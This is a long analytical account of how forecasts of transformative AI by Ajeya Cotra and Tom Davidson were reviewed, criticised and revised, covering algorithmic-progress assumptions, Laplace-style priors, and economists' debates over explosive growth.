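Readers checked the new figures within days. Cotra had also said that her probability would reach 10% by about 2026. Her figures therefore rose by only five percentage points in the four years to 2030, then by 20 in the next six, and several commenters thought the dip made no sense. Others objected to the fall from almost four points a year before 2040 to one point a year afterwards. Cotra answered that spending on AI was growing unsustainably fast and that progress would slow when spending levelled off, though she expected her numbers to shift if she thought about them more. A commenter replied that she would need to be very sure that this would happen around 2040 in particular.

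No final version of the report seems to have appeared. The host still called it a draft in AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors with Ajeya Cotra* (2021), a podcast interview from eight months after the release, and so did Cotra in August 2022. The third volume of LessWrong's *Best of LessWrong* books included Alexander's blog post, *Biological Anchors*, a critic's summary of the report, as a shorter replacement for both Cotra's draft and Yudkowsky's essay.

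People relied on the numbers in the biological anchors report even though it was labeled a draft. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Karnofsky told lay readers that he found it the most informative forecast, but warned that its many assumptions and uncertain estimates made it less reliable.

In the winter of 2025–26, LessWrong users disputed how much Open Philanthropy had depended on the draft. In the discussion around *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky argued that if the organisation had sponsored and cited Cotra's work, this reflected badly on the organisation, more than on her. He believed his 2021 essay had been right and had almost no effect at Open Philanthropy. One commenter questioned whether Cotra's forecast had aged worse than Yudkowsky's. Her median in 2020 was 2050, but in 2017 he had made an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that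 AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030. Another commenter thought that comparing medians exaggerates such disagreements, and that people with very short timelines should also lose credit for the probability they had put on years that had since passed without AGI.

Karnofsky answered Yudkowsky's essay at length within weeks, so Yudkowsky was wrong if he meant that nobody at Open Philanthropy had engaged with it. But there is no sign that the essay changed the report. Cotra did not list it among the reasons for her 2022 update, and no editor was expecting a revision.

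### Davidson's model of takeoff speeds

In January 2023 Tom Davidson released a draft report on takeoff speeds through a forum post called *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. He asked whether human-level AI would arrive suddenly or follow many years of nearly as capable systems. He kept Cotra's basic model, in which AI gets steadily more capable with more training computation and better algorithms, but changed its assumptions about how fast both grow.

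Cotra had extended past trends in hardware and software as simple curves. Davidson instead tied progress to the amount of research that goes into it. In his model, AI that can do some hardware and software research adds to the total research effort, and the extra effort produces better AI, which can do still more of the research. According to Alexander's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), adding this feedback moved the median date of AGI from 2053 to 2043.

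The review of Davidson's report overlapped with the work on Cotra's. Davidson credited Kokotajlo with helping him explain the framework. Five months before Davidson posted his draft, Cotra had thanked him in her update for research on the same feedback effect. The two forecasts are therefore more like successive versions of one model than separate estimates, and their agreement on a date around 2040 is weaker evidence for that date than it might seem.

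Epoch, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, built a web tool for Davidson's model that let readers enter new assumptions and get a new forecast without editing any code. In a February 2025 LessWrong post, John Crox used the model to argue that the world might be entering "crunch time". Crox compared Davidson's assumptions with Epoch's data for the years since 2020 and Epoch's projections of what AI companies planned to do next. Alexander used this comparison to work out where Davidson and Cotra had gone wrong.

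| | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch's data and projections |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain from better algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Yearly growth in effective computation, all causes | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |
| Years needed to grow by a factor of 10¹² | About 22 | About 12 |

The bottom row is arithmetic based on Alexander's figure of 12 orders of magnitude for the total growth required. It assumes constant growth, whereas Cotra expected spending to level off, which is one reason her date was later than 2042. Davidson and Cotra came fairly close on spending and the price of computing, but they ignored the growing length of training runs. Most of the gap came from algorithms, where Davidson had the same problem as Cotra.

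Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030 when Epoch's numbers replace his own. Crox could produce that result only because the model was public and its inputs were separate from its structure. But the calculation tests the inputs much better than the structure. If Davidson was wrong about how research effort turns into progress, better data won't reveal the error, and nobody can yet compare the predicted date with the real one.

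### Had anyone flagged the input that failed?

Alexander attributes most of Cotra's error to her estimate of algorithmic progress, which Cotra was the first to question. She wrote in the draft that she had done "very little research" on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained image-recognition networks dating from 2012 to 2019 until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 model. By 2019, the computation required had fallen by a factor of 44, halving about every 16 months. For an older survey by Katja Grace, Cotra relied on Christiano's recollection that the halving times ranged from 13 to 36 months.

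She then chose a slower rate, a halving about every 2.5 years. She argued that researchers can aim directly at a benchmark such as image recognition, but not at the cost of training a transformative system that does not yet exist. She expected many readers to change the figure, and thought some would prefer a faster rate. According to Alexander, later research found that progress is much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements, and matching AlexNet had become one of the easy ones.

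Several outsiders questioned Cotra's assumption about the rate of algorithmic progress. In his comment for LessWrong's review, which closed by February 2022, Kokotajlo worried that the computation needed for training might fall faster than she projected. Barnett objected to her using a single number for the rate, but he leaned towards slower progress because he expected it to suffer if hardware slowed down. Under the *Two-year update*, one commenter asked whether Cotra still assumed that efficiency doubled every 2.5 years, since he had heard from people such as Jaime Sevilla of Epoch that one year was closer to recent data. Another pointed out that even her main source had found faster progress than she assumed. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist quoted her admission that she had spent little time on this forecast and noted that it rested on one paper about image classifiers.

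None of this made her change the rate directly. In the update, she raised her starting estimate of computing power per dollar and said that growing investment and AI's help with research would probably speed up algorithmic progress. A journal referee could have required her to justify departing from the published 16 months or to show results for a range of rates.

That would have fixed only part of the problem. A halving every 16 months makes algorithms about 1.7 times more efficient each year, and a halving every year makes them twice as efficient. On a logarithmic scale, which is what matters for the date, the first figure would have closed less than a third of the gap between Cotra's 1.3 and Epoch's 3.0, and the second about half. The reviewers had identified the weak input, but their best numbers for it in 2022 were also too low.

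Marius Hobbhahn, later of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, changed several inputs to Cotra's model at once. He thought that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed, and that her model was overconfident because it treated this rate and the price of computing as fixed numbers. His version gave a median of 2036 for when enough computation to train transformative AI would be available, and a 10% chance of this happening by 2025.

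## Three academic reviews of the 2021 report on priors for AI timelines

Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* went through a more formal review than Cotra's draft. Academics commented on the full text before he released it on 25 March 2021, and he published their reviews with his replies. Davidson mentioned three academic reviewers but thanked four people for reviewing the full report, so two of them probably wrote a joint review, most likely Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, philosophers at the Australian National University. The others were Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist at Cornell who studies reasoning under uncertainty. Ben Garfinkel, Carl Shulman, Phil Trammell and Max Daniel had reviewed earlier drafts.

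None of the four academics specialises in building AI systems. This matters less than it would for Cotra's report because Davidson left the state of AI out of his calculation, so he mostly needed reviewers to check an argument about probability.

### The formula

Davidson started from Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century method for estimating how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all one knows is how often it has risen before. The rule assumes that each trial has the same unknown chance of success, and that every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at the start. After n failures in a row, the probability that the next trial succeeds is 1/(n + 2). Counting each year from 1957 to 2020 as a failed attempt at AGI gives n = 64, so the probability of AGI is 1/66 for 2021 and about 20% for the whole period from 2021 to 2036.

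He thought this was too high, because the same rule gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten. The early figures also depend on an arbitrary choice of trial length. If a trial lasts a month instead of a year, the ten-year figure rises to 99%.

Davidson addressed this by letting the user choose f, the probability that the first trial succeeds. After n failures, the probability that the next trial succeeds is 1/(1/f + n), which is Laplace's rule when f is 1/2. In the general version, n is divided by a number of "virtual successes", which controls how quickly failure lowers the estimate. Davidson favoured between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes and used 1 for his central estimate.

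The probability of AGI within the next k years is 1 minus the product of the yearly chances of failure. Most terms in the product cancel, so the probability simplifies to k/(1/f + n + k − 1). With f = 1/300, the probability of AGI between 2021 and 2100 is 80/(300 + 64 + 79), or about 18%.

| First-trial probability f | Chance in 2021 | By 2036 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1/66 | 20% | 55% |
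| 1/100 | 1/164 | 9% | 33% |
| 1/300 | 1/364 | 4% | 18% |
| 1/1000 | 1/1064 | 1.5% | 7% |

The last three rows use Davidson's own high, central and low choices of f. For these, the formula reproduces the results in *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, Davidson's shorter post accompanying the report.

He chose f by comparing AGI with other developments. He gave most weight to ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, and judged that such a project should be given at least a 5% chance of success in its first 50 years. The formula then gives an f of about 1/950, which he rounded to 1/1000. For the upper limit, he relied partly on how rarely technology transforms work and society. He counted two historical cases, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions, and assumed that such changes are more likely in years of faster technological progress. Davidson called all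 these arguments fairly weak and thought that someone could reasonably choose numbers that differed from his by a factor of three or more.

To reach his headline figure of 8% by 2036, which is not in the table, he also defined trials by the growth of the inputs to AI research. A 4% increase in the number of researchers, typical for a scientific field, counts as one trial, so a field growing at 11% a year has nearly three trials a year. This raises the central estimate from 4% to 8%. A similar calculation with computing power gives 15%. He then averaged these approaches, including a 10% initial weight on AGI being impossible, and reduced the weight of any approach that implied AGI was likely before 2020.

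### Hanson on scattered assumptions

Hanson dated his review 9 December 2020, more than three months before publication. He began *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020) by describing an ideal mathematical paper, in which the abstract and introduction make the assumptions and conclusions clear, so a reader who trusts the author not to make mistakes can skip the rest. In less ideal papers, he wrote, readers have to search the text because "key assumptions are scattered throughout the paper".

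The published report only partly meets Hanson's standard. Its executive summary lists the four inputs that define a calculation (the first-trial probability, the number of virtual successes, the starting date and the definition of a trial) and tabulates the weights behind the low, central and high estimates. But the computing forecasts behind the central estimate of 8%, including a hundredfold fall in the cost of computation by 2036, are in a footnote. Davidson took them from Cotra's draft, so the estimate is not fully independent of her work. His main defence of treating research as a series of trials is in Appendix 12, which he told readers was "particularly important". Someone who read only the summary would know which numbers mattered most but would not see the main argument for the form of the model.

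### Halpern on using a single probability

Halpern answered a written questionnaire that asked him to summarise the argument, judge whether the report covered the main considerations, and name any major issue to address before publication. It also asked whether a probability other than the draft's 7% by 2036 (range 1 to 17%) would have seemed more appropriate. Unlike a journal's form, it did not ask whether the report should be published.

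He did not offer one. He objected to the goal of producing a single estimate, though he thought that if this was the goal, Davidson's was "probably as reasonable as any other". He called the report the most serious attempt he had seen to estimate when someone would develop AGI, but said he wouldn't bet money on its conclusions.

Halpern's main complaint was that one probability can't express how much a person knows. A coin known to be fair and a coin of unknown bias both get a probability of 1/2 for heads, though someone might sensibly bet on them differently. Davidson's averaging similarly merges many different views about AGI into a single number, which hides how far apart they were. Halpern wanted him to keep a set of weighted probability distributions. He also noted that Davidson gave ranges without saying how confident he was in them. In the published executive summary, Davidson calls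 1 to 18% a "large confidence interval" but still does not state its confidence level.

Halpern thought this mattered because such forecasts are meant to help people decide what to do. With a single probability, the usual rule is to choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is its average payoff weighted by probability. With a set of distributions, he preferred "minimax weighted expected regret", a rule he had developed with Samantha Leung. Regret is how much less an action yields than the best available action would have. To apply the rule, one calculates each action's expected regret under every distribution, multiplies it by that distribution's weight, and chooses the action whose largest weighted regret is smallest.

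Davidson accepted that combining the distributions was a substantive choice, and gave an example in which it changes the decision. Investing in AI safety has a payoff of 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far away, while not investing has a payoff of 1 either way. Someone gives equal weight to five distributions, one implying that AGI is near and four that it is far away. The expected payoff is 3/5 from investing and 1 from not investing, so someone maximising expected utility would not invest. The worst regret is 1 from investing (if AGI is far away) and 2 from not investing (if it is near), so someone following Halpern's rule would invest.

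The result in this example depends on the equal weights. If the distribution on which AGI is near had less than half the weight of each of the others, its weighted regret would be the smaller one, and both rules would recommend not investing. Halpern's rule guards against a bad outcome that a single average can hide, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give each distribution.

Davidson kept the single probability. He replied that he had wanted to start with the simplest analysis, and that comparing decision rules would require a much more ambitious report, one that listed possible actions and gave each a value depending on when AGI arrived. This is a fair limit on the scope of one report, but Open Philanthropy had commissioned the forecasts to help it decide how to spend money. Davidson did publish estimates for different inputs alongside his average, so a funder could try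 Halpern's rule on them if it supplied its own values for the actions.

### Halpern on chances that change over time

Halpern also thought Davidson had not paid enough attention to changes in the probability of success. If AGI requires three breakthroughs in sequence, the parameters need recalculating after each one. A government hostile to AI research might take power, or one country might attack another to stop it from getting AGI first. Halpern suspected that ten smart people would think of other factors the report had missed, and he wanted it to allow explicitly for such "unknown unknowns".

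Davidson agreed that the report probably left out considerations of this kind, and said that readers should treat it as one perspective on when AGI might arrive. The published version includes models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. At first these models give AGI a much lower probability than the simple model does, but after a few decades their estimates of the chance that the next trial succeeds are within a factor of two of the simple model's. This happens because the sequential models don't specify how many steps were left in 2020, so there might have been only one. Anyone who believes that several hard steps remained has a reason to reject the result, but that belief depends on evidence about the state of AI, which Davidson had excluded from the start.

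Davidson also tested how much his results depend on the chance of success falling as failures accumulate. Keeping the annual probability fixed at f, regardless of past failures, raises the estimate for 2036 from 4.2% to 5.2% when f is 1/300, and from 8.9% to 15% when f is 1/100. Changing f from 1/1000 to 1/100 multiplies the estimate by six when the probability is allowed to fall. This supports his view that the inputs matter more than the shape of the distribution, at least among the shapes he tried. He acknowledged that the argument was not conclusive and listed eleven other distributions that someone might explore.

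### What changed before publication

Two edits can be traced to Halpern's comments. He had pointed out that if the number of AI researchers kept growing exponentially, it would eventually exceed the human population, and that Davidson's use of the word "equilibrium" was confusing. He had also asked what Davidson meant by an "adequate" collection of distributions. Davidson marked both passages as edited for clarity and explained that by "adequate" he meant that a different collection with similarly chosen inputs would change the results by at most a factor of two.

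The central estimate rose from 7% in Halpern's questionnaire to 8% in the published report, and the top of the range rose from 17% to 18%. Halpern's review did not call for either change.

Other suggestions had less effect. Halpern recommended comparing the report with work on the likelihood of disasters, such as the Doomsday Clock, and with economists' research on breakthroughs. Davidson's reply focuses on decision rules and does not address this suggestion, and his published list of sources does not include the Clock. Halpern also thought the record of solved mathematical conjectures was relevant evidence about breakthroughs in general. Davidson kept that comparison but gave it the least weight of the four he used.

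Reviewers proposed many other comparisons, which Davidson listed in a footnote to the summary. They included hard business problems, the gap between the first idea for a technology and its realisation, and very hard ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold cheaply. Some could support much lower values of f, since people have wanted to live forever for thousands of years without success. Davidson conceded that other authors would have reached somewhat different probabilities, but he did not calculate results for these comparisons.

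### The interactive tool

Tom Adamczewski checked the report's calculations and built an online tool that shows the assumptions behind Davidson's low, central and high estimates. Readers could enter their own inputs in the tool, including different values for Davidson's intuitive weights, without rebuilding the model.

Some errors remained in the text after the checking. In the summary, Davidson divides 11 by 4 and gets 3.75 trials a year instead of 2.75. The mistake seems to be confined to that sentence, because 2.75 gives about 8% by 2036, his published figure, while 3.75 gives about 10%, assuming the number of researchers grew at 11% throughout the period. An appendix to the full report has 1/100 where its formula gives 1/1000. Neither error affects the conclusions.

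The tool also lets readers rule out AGI up to a year of their choice. When Davidson ruled it out up to the end of 2028, the probability of AGI by 2036 roughly halved. In the simplest version, with f = 1/300, ruling it out up to the end of 2025 lowers the probability from 4.2% to 2.9%. This is odd because AI systems improved enormously in the five years to the end of 2025, but the formula treats those years only as five more failures, with less time left before the deadline.

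### Forum criticism of the trials

Some forum readers thought Davidson had been too quick to reject Laplace's rule. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum was still tempted to use it, and calculated that it would give about a 10% probability of AGI by 2036 if AGI were ruled out until 2028. Davidson answered that his own central estimate would be about 4% under that assumption. He also pointed out that giving Laplace's rule some weight can lead to a low estimate. If someone starts with 20% on AGI being impossible and 80% on Laplace's rule, the failure to develop AGI so far raises the weight on impossibility above 90%, because under the rule AGI would probably have arrived long before 2020. The probability of AGI by 2036 then falls below 2%. Replacing Laplace's rule with f = 1/100 gives about 6%, although it assigns a much lower probability to AGI in the early years.

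In the same discussion, Davidson admitted that knowing AGI had not arrived might have influenced his range for f. If so, he had counted that evidence twice, once in choosing f and again in n, and his estimates were too low.

Epoch AI published a visual guide to the report, *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), with feedback from Davidson. A commenter on a forum copy of the guide raised a more basic objection, that it made no sense to talk about a clear-cut "first trial", let alone to give it a probability that bears on all the later ones. He called the framework "useless", not even semi-informative. A respondent defended the use of trials, noting that people commonly apply Laplace's rule to events that have never happened. The respondent was more sympathetic to the complaint about a constant chance of success, but pointed to Davidson's extended models and Appendix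 12.

The objection is right that nobody can say much about the chance of AGI in 1957, but f can be set without estimating that chance. With one virtual success, choosing f = 1/300 is equivalent to assuming a 50% chance of AGI within the first 299 years of research. Davidson argued in the appendix that the distribution over the total effort required could be treated as fundamental and the trials as a convenient way to describe it. A critic can then dispute the 299 years directly, though the evidence for that number is still a few loose historical comparisons that Davidson himself called weak.

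## Economists' reviews of the 2021 report on explosive growth

Davidson's report on explosive growth came out three months after the one on priors. For this report, he could consult growth economists, who have an established field with shared models and data. Several of his reviewers had written papers that he relied on.

Davidson based much of his case on a feedback loop. For most of history, new ideas such as better farming methods allowed more people to survive, and more people had more ideas, so growth sped up. From about 1880, people in richer countries had fewer children even as their wealth grew, which broke the loop, and growth settled at a steady rate. AI systems that could replace human workers might restore the loop, because society could use its extra output to build more of them, and they would produce more ideas. Many standard growth models also predict explosive growth if capital,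 such as machines and software, can fully replace labour.

### The reviewers

In the acknowledgements, Davidson distinguishes people who commented on the report from people who reviewed drafts in depth. An appendix links to eight reviews whose authors agreed to publication.

| Reviewer | What Davidson thanks them for | Review in the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Ben Jones, Dietrich Vollrath, Paul Gaggl | Comments on the report | Yes, of the final version |
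| Chad Jones | Comments on the report | No |
| Anton Korinek, Jakub Growiec, Phil Trammell, Ben Garfinkel | Reviewing drafts in depth | Yes |
| David Roodman, Carl Shulman | Reviewing drafts in depth | No |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Not in the acknowledgements | Yes, of the final version |
| Harry Mallinson | Reviewing the code | No |

Chad Jones, Roodman and Shulman may have withheld permission to publish their comments, or may never have written them up as a review. Readers therefore can't see what Chad Jones, a Stanford economist, thought of Davidson's use of "semi-endogenous" models, in which ideas get harder to find and steady growth requires ever more researchers. His comments matter most of the three for judging the theory, because Davidson put about 75% weight on these models and Chad Jones is the economist most closely associated with them.

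Ben Jones and Chad Jones had written a paper on AI and growth with Philippe Aghion, and Trammell and Korinek had surveyed the literature. Davidson listed both works among those he had studied most closely. A journal editor would probably have asked some of the same people for reviews. But economists who write about AI and growth already think the subject deserves their time, so the list of reviewers may leave out those who would have dismissed it.

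Mallinson checked the code that Davidson wrote for the report, and Guilhermo Costa proved some of its mathematical results. Davidson does not say whether Mallinson found any errors.

### Ben Jones on ratios and bottlenecks

Ben Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, called the report balanced and clear, but his intuition was that 30% growth is substantially less likely than the report suggested. He declined to give a probability and said only that such growth seemed "very unlikely" to him.

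Jones objected to Davidson's argument from history. Growth had already risen tenfold, from 0.3% a year to 3%, so Davidson thought another tenfold rise, to 30%, had some precedent. Jones pointed out that the ratio depends heavily on the growth rate in the distant past, which nobody knows well. If growth started at 0.03%, it has risen a hundredfold, which would make 300% growth seem possible too, and if it started at zero, the ratio is infinite. The change in percentage points depends much less on the starting rate. Growth has risen by about three points in each case, and it has never risen by anything like 30.

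Jones also illustrated 30% growth by writing that it would make people 1,000 times richer after 25 years. The correct figure is 1.3²⁵, or about 700. He had rounded income's doubling time from 2.64 years to 2.5, which gives ten doublings in 25 years. Davidson repeated the 1,000 in his reply without correcting it. The error hardly affects the argument. Jones put American income at about 100 times the level people need to avoid starvation, so 25 years of 30% growth would multiply income by seven times as much as all of history has, instead of ten times.

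His main argument was that industries that improve slowly become bottlenecks. When an industry becomes much more productive, its prices fall and it shrinks as a share of the economy, so the slower industries come to determine overall growth, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one machine, but agriculture has fallen from about half of American output to a couple of percent. The cost of computing has improved by more than 30% a year, yet American productivity growth seems, if anything, to have slowed.

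Jones doubted that automating every task would be enough to escape this. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but adding more of them wouldn't get anyone across town faster and might make traffic worse. Someone would have to invent a much faster vehicle. AI might help with inventions too, but scientists need experiments to choose between theories, and an AI system that needed a larger particle collider would have to wait for people to build one. Owners of old equipment and workers with old skills would also try to block the changes.

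Davidson agreed that the ratio was sensitive and said this made him less inclined to rely on the argument, but he still found it "somewhat persuasive". He imagined two economists in 1600 discussing whether growth could reach 3%. One says that growth has already risen tenfold, from 0.03% to 0.3%, and could do so again. The other raises Jones's objections and turns out to be wrong. To prevent infinite ratios, Davidson also proposed using only a past growth rate that lasted through several doublings of the world economy.

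The story about 1600 is a fair answer to anyone who says that a tenfold rise in growth is impossible, but it is weaker evidence that one will happen by a given date. In the data Davidson used, growth passed 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, so the optimistic economist in 1600 would have waited three centuries. Davidson thought the ratio justified looking at how such growth might happen, and the bottlenecks matter to that question. He did not claim that the ratio proved his case.

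He suggested ways for income to rise quickly without much new infrastructure. Some people already consume more than $1 million worth of goods and services a year, about 100 times average world income. If AI raised everyone to that level in 18 years, growth would average about 30% a year. AI systems could also provide expert medical, legal and business advice in huge quantities, and could guide less skilled workers through practical jobs.

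Jones answered that this was a different theory. Models of AI and growth are about countries at the technological frontier, whereas poor countries mostly fail to use existing technology, often because of corruption, conflict or weak property rights. He saw no account of how AI would fix those problems. He also said that, because of bottlenecks, income per person would rise by only 50% even if AI became infinitely productive in half of all economic tasks.

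Davidson got a fourfold increase from the same assumption. The difference comes from the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one product can make up for less of another. In a simple model where all tasks start out equally important, if a share s of them becomes infinitely productive and the rest stay the same, output rises by a factor of (1 − s)^(−σ/(1 − σ)). Davidson used σ = 2/3, which he understood to be standard. With s = 1/2, this gives 2² = 4. Jones did not say what value he used, but a 50% increase in this formula requires a σ of about 0.37.

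This difference greatly changes how much AI would have to automate. Ten years of 30% growth multiplies output by nearly 14. By the same formula, reaching that would require AI to become infinitely productive in about 73% of tasks if Davidson's elasticity is right, and in about 99% if the lower value is. But even Davidson's fourfold increase would sustain only about five years of 30% growth. He acknowledged that AI would then have to start improving other parts of the economy, and thought it might, for example by inventing treatments that greatly extend life.

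Jones and Davidson ended the exchange closer than Jones's opening suggests. Jones correctly pointed out that a century of 30% growth would multiply income 250 billion times, and he called sustained growth at that rate very extreme. He found it more plausible for a limited period, "like a decade". Davidson agreed that such growth in income per person becomes less plausible the longer it lasts. On political resistance, he argued that if even one region let AI automate its economy, others would copy it or that region would come to dominate world output. The published exchange ends there without resolving the disagreement over 50% and fourfold, though a journal editor could have asked each of them to show the calculation.

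### Demand and the limits of consumption

Davidson cites Vollrath's book *Fully Grown* on slowing growth. In a written questionnaire, Vollrath said the probability of explosive growth would be practically zero if AI could replace humans in all tasks. He gave a probability of about 20% for explosive growth in productivity, meaning output per unit of input.

He separated the two because people may use higher productivity to work less. If real wages grow by 10% a year, they double about every seven years, so someone who starts work at 21 earns about four times as much by 35 and might well retire. If people work and invest sufficiently less, output might not grow at all. Davidson replied that people could work less without reducing output if robots did the work. Vollrath accepted that this was probably right eventually, but asked how many robot servants a family would want.

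Vollrath's other objection was similar to Jones's point about bottlenecks, but he based it on what people want to buy. Suppose productivity grows by 50% a year in one product and 10% in another, and people want some of each. As the first gets cheaper, they spend a smaller share of their income on it, just as someone who can afford ten refrigerators buys one and spends the rest on other things, such as a holiday. Overall growth then falls towards 10%. Vollrath thought this might be avoided if AI improved every product quickly or invented entirely new ones, or if some products were better substitutes for each other than he supposed.

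Davidson mentioned three things that might keep demand growing. Poor countries could catch up with rich ones, which would multiply world output by about six. People could then aim for the incomes of today's rich. Countries competing for military power might also keep spending on weapons however cheap they became. Vollrath agreed about poor countries and weapons, but he didn't think the example of a rich person like Jeff Bezos supported the argument. Most of Bezos's income goes into investments, and what he does buy is likely to be labour-intensive by design, such as a suit made from hand-spun yarn.

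Vollrath imagined 99 ordinary people who consume one unit of goods each, with each unit requiring one unit of input, and one Bezos who consumes 10,000 units that require two each. If everyone consumed like Bezos, productivity would fall slightly, from just over 1/2 to exactly 1/2. But output, which Davidson had asked about, would grow almost a hundredfold, from 10,099 units to a million. The example is therefore a problem for explosive growth only if the extra inputs are unavailable, and in Davidson's scenario robots can build more robots.

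Vollrath conceded other points later in the conversation. He agreed that people might want better health without limit, and might keep building robots to research it. He was sure that productivity would reach a maximum, but accepted that this maximum might be 100 or 1,000 times today's level. At 30% growth a year, productivity would rise a hundredfold in less than 18 years. He did not withdraw his estimate of practically zero, but it seems too low given the possibilities he accepted.

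*Comments from reviewer*, a more favourable review of a few pages, is unsigned, but Davidson's appendix attributes it to Gaggl. He spent about seven hours on the review, including reading the 95-page report and its background material. Gaggl found Davidson's assessment quite reasonable and agreed that AI might produce explosive growth for a time, but he doubted that the growth would last.

To test this, Gaggl took $4 billion, roughly the increase in Bill Gates's wealth over a year, as the most one person could consume annually. Average world output per person was about $23,000, and would reach $4 billion in 46 years at 30% growth or in more than 600 years at 2%. He thought people might have little reason to want more output at that point. The arithmetic is right, but an increase in wealth is a poor measure of consumption, as Vollrath's remarks about Bezos suggest. If the limit were $1 million,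 output per person would reach it in about 14 years at 30% growth.

Davidson suggested that better technology could keep raising the value of what people consume without using more resources. Gaggl agreed that growth might continue for many reasons, but thought people might come to want more variety instead of more output. He also asked why anyone should expect humans to stay in charge once AI was producing the ideas, a question outside the report's scope.

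### Changes after the draft reviews

Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, reviewed an earlier version of the report in *Comments on GWP Growth* and said he had not gone through all of it in detail. Davidson later added notes on what he had changed. Korinek asked what exactly was supposed to grow. Gross world product counts goods that people consume or invest in, so an AI economy might double every year while the human economy grew slowly. He compared the two economies to islands that trade with each other. The AIs buy oil and sell remarkable services, but these services are only a small part of what humans consume, and rising energy prices offset some of the benefit.

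Davidson kept gross world product as his measure and mentioned Korinek's scenario in a footnote to the published report, calling it an intriguing possibility. In that scenario, AI could transform the world without meeting Davidson's definition of explosive growth or Cotra's definition of transformative AI.

Other comments changed the text more directly. Korinek wanted Davidson to focus less on labour and more on which inputs people can build up by investing output, and on whether doubling all those inputs more than doubles output. Davidson rewrote the report in these terms. He also clarified the difference between models that explain technological progress and models that assume it.

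Korinek also warned that economists don't fully understand the patterns they extrapolate. Organisms stayed microscopic for billions of years and then grew to the size of dinosaurs, but extrapolating that trend would have predicted animals tall enough to touch the moon by now. Davidson agreed, and made it clearer that all the growth models might be missing something important. Vollrath later made a similar point about his daughter's weight, which tripled in her first year and at that rate would have reached 2.7 billion pounds by age 18. Vollrath thought the report treated explosive growth as the default. Davidson said he had not intended this, and edited the abstract.

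The published report kept one argument for doubting steady exponential growth despite objections from both economists. Davidson thought it was hard to find a theory that predicts such growth without a "knife-edge" condition, meaning a parameter that must have exactly the right value. Vollrath thought this was unfair to the semi-endogenous models, which need only a growing number of researchers and no such parameter. Korinek said that any theory with predictive power restricts what can happen, and that the restriction should be judged by whether it is plausible and fits the evidence.

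Korinek's questionnaire included a question about whether Davidson should work towards publishing, which Halpern's questionnaire on the priors report did not. Korinek thought the report would be useful once Davidson had added some generalisations and qualifications. This is close to a referee's recommendation, except that Davidson and his employer made the decision themselves. Korinek later built a growth model with Davidson and two others and discussed it in the podcast episode *Will AI transform economic growth?*

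### The published probabilities

In his blog post, Davidson explained his headline estimate of at least a 10% chance of explosive growth. He multiplied the probability that human-level AI arrives early enough, which he put at more than 30%, by the probability that explosive growth then follows, which he put at more than a third.

The report's appendix gives Davidson's actual best guesses, which are higher. He put about 45% on AI that could do the work of a remote employee by 2080. He put 80% on such AI having a strong tendency to cause explosive growth and 25% on some unexpected bottleneck preventing it. Multiplying 0.45 × 0.8 × 0.75 gives 27%. If he had directly estimated the probability of explosive growth given such AI, he would have picked about 75% instead of the 60% this method gives.

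The economists' reviews bear mainly on the 25% probability Davidson gave to a bottleneck, a question on which he wrote that he had done "very little research". Jones's review centred on bottlenecks. With Davidson's other inputs, the overall probability falls below 10% only if the probability of a bottleneck is above about 72%. Someone who agreed with Jones might go that high, though Jones gave no number. Accepting Vollrath's estimate would mean replacing Davidson's 60% with a number close to zero.

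There is no public record of Davidson's probabilities before the reviews, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reviews changed them. The published probabilities are much higher than Vollrath's answer implies, and probably higher than Jones would have accepted. Davidson published both reviews in full with his replies, so readers can choose a different figure for bottlenecks, but he did not show how doing so would change the result.

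The 45% has a different weakness, because Davidson gave 70% of the weight to Cotra's framework, and the economists reviewing his growth theory were not checking her estimates of computing power. He gave the rest of the weight to a survey of AI researchers and his own report on priors. His 27% depends partly on Cotra's dates, so it isn't separate evidence for them.

Davidson did report that other experts disagreed. In a 2018 survey about growth to 2100, every participant thought it at least 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average. Strictly, this leaves room for a 9% chance of explosive growth, but Davidson thought the answers implied far less than 1%. He also gave reasons to discount the answers. The participants rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10, and the survey did not mention advanced AI, show them the long acceleration of growth, or ask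 about unlikely outcomes. These objections are sensible, but Jones and Vollrath reviewed his full argument and still thought explosive growth very unlikely.

### Davidson's review of a colleague's growth model

Davidson's report was a review of Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. In Roodman's model, the growth rate is proportional to output raised to a power B, apart from random shocks. If B is zero, growth is steady. With data going back to 10,000 BCE, the estimate of B is 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. The model's median date for growth to pass 30% is 2043, and its median date for output to become infinite is 2047.

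Davidson thought Roodman's model should be trusted only if more output leads to more workers, as it did before 1880. This would become true again if AI could replace human labour, so the date it gave could not be used to predict when such AI would arrive. Korinek agreed when asked about this in the questionnaire.

The other problem was that the shocks in Roodman's model are independent of each other. The model therefore treats a long period of slow growth as a run of bad luck and predicts an immediate recovery. With B at 0.55 and infinite output predicted for 2047, the formula implies growth of nearly 7% in 2020, more than twice the average since 1900. Davidson noted that even if the world economy stayed the same size for a million years, the model would still predict that rapid growth was about to resume.

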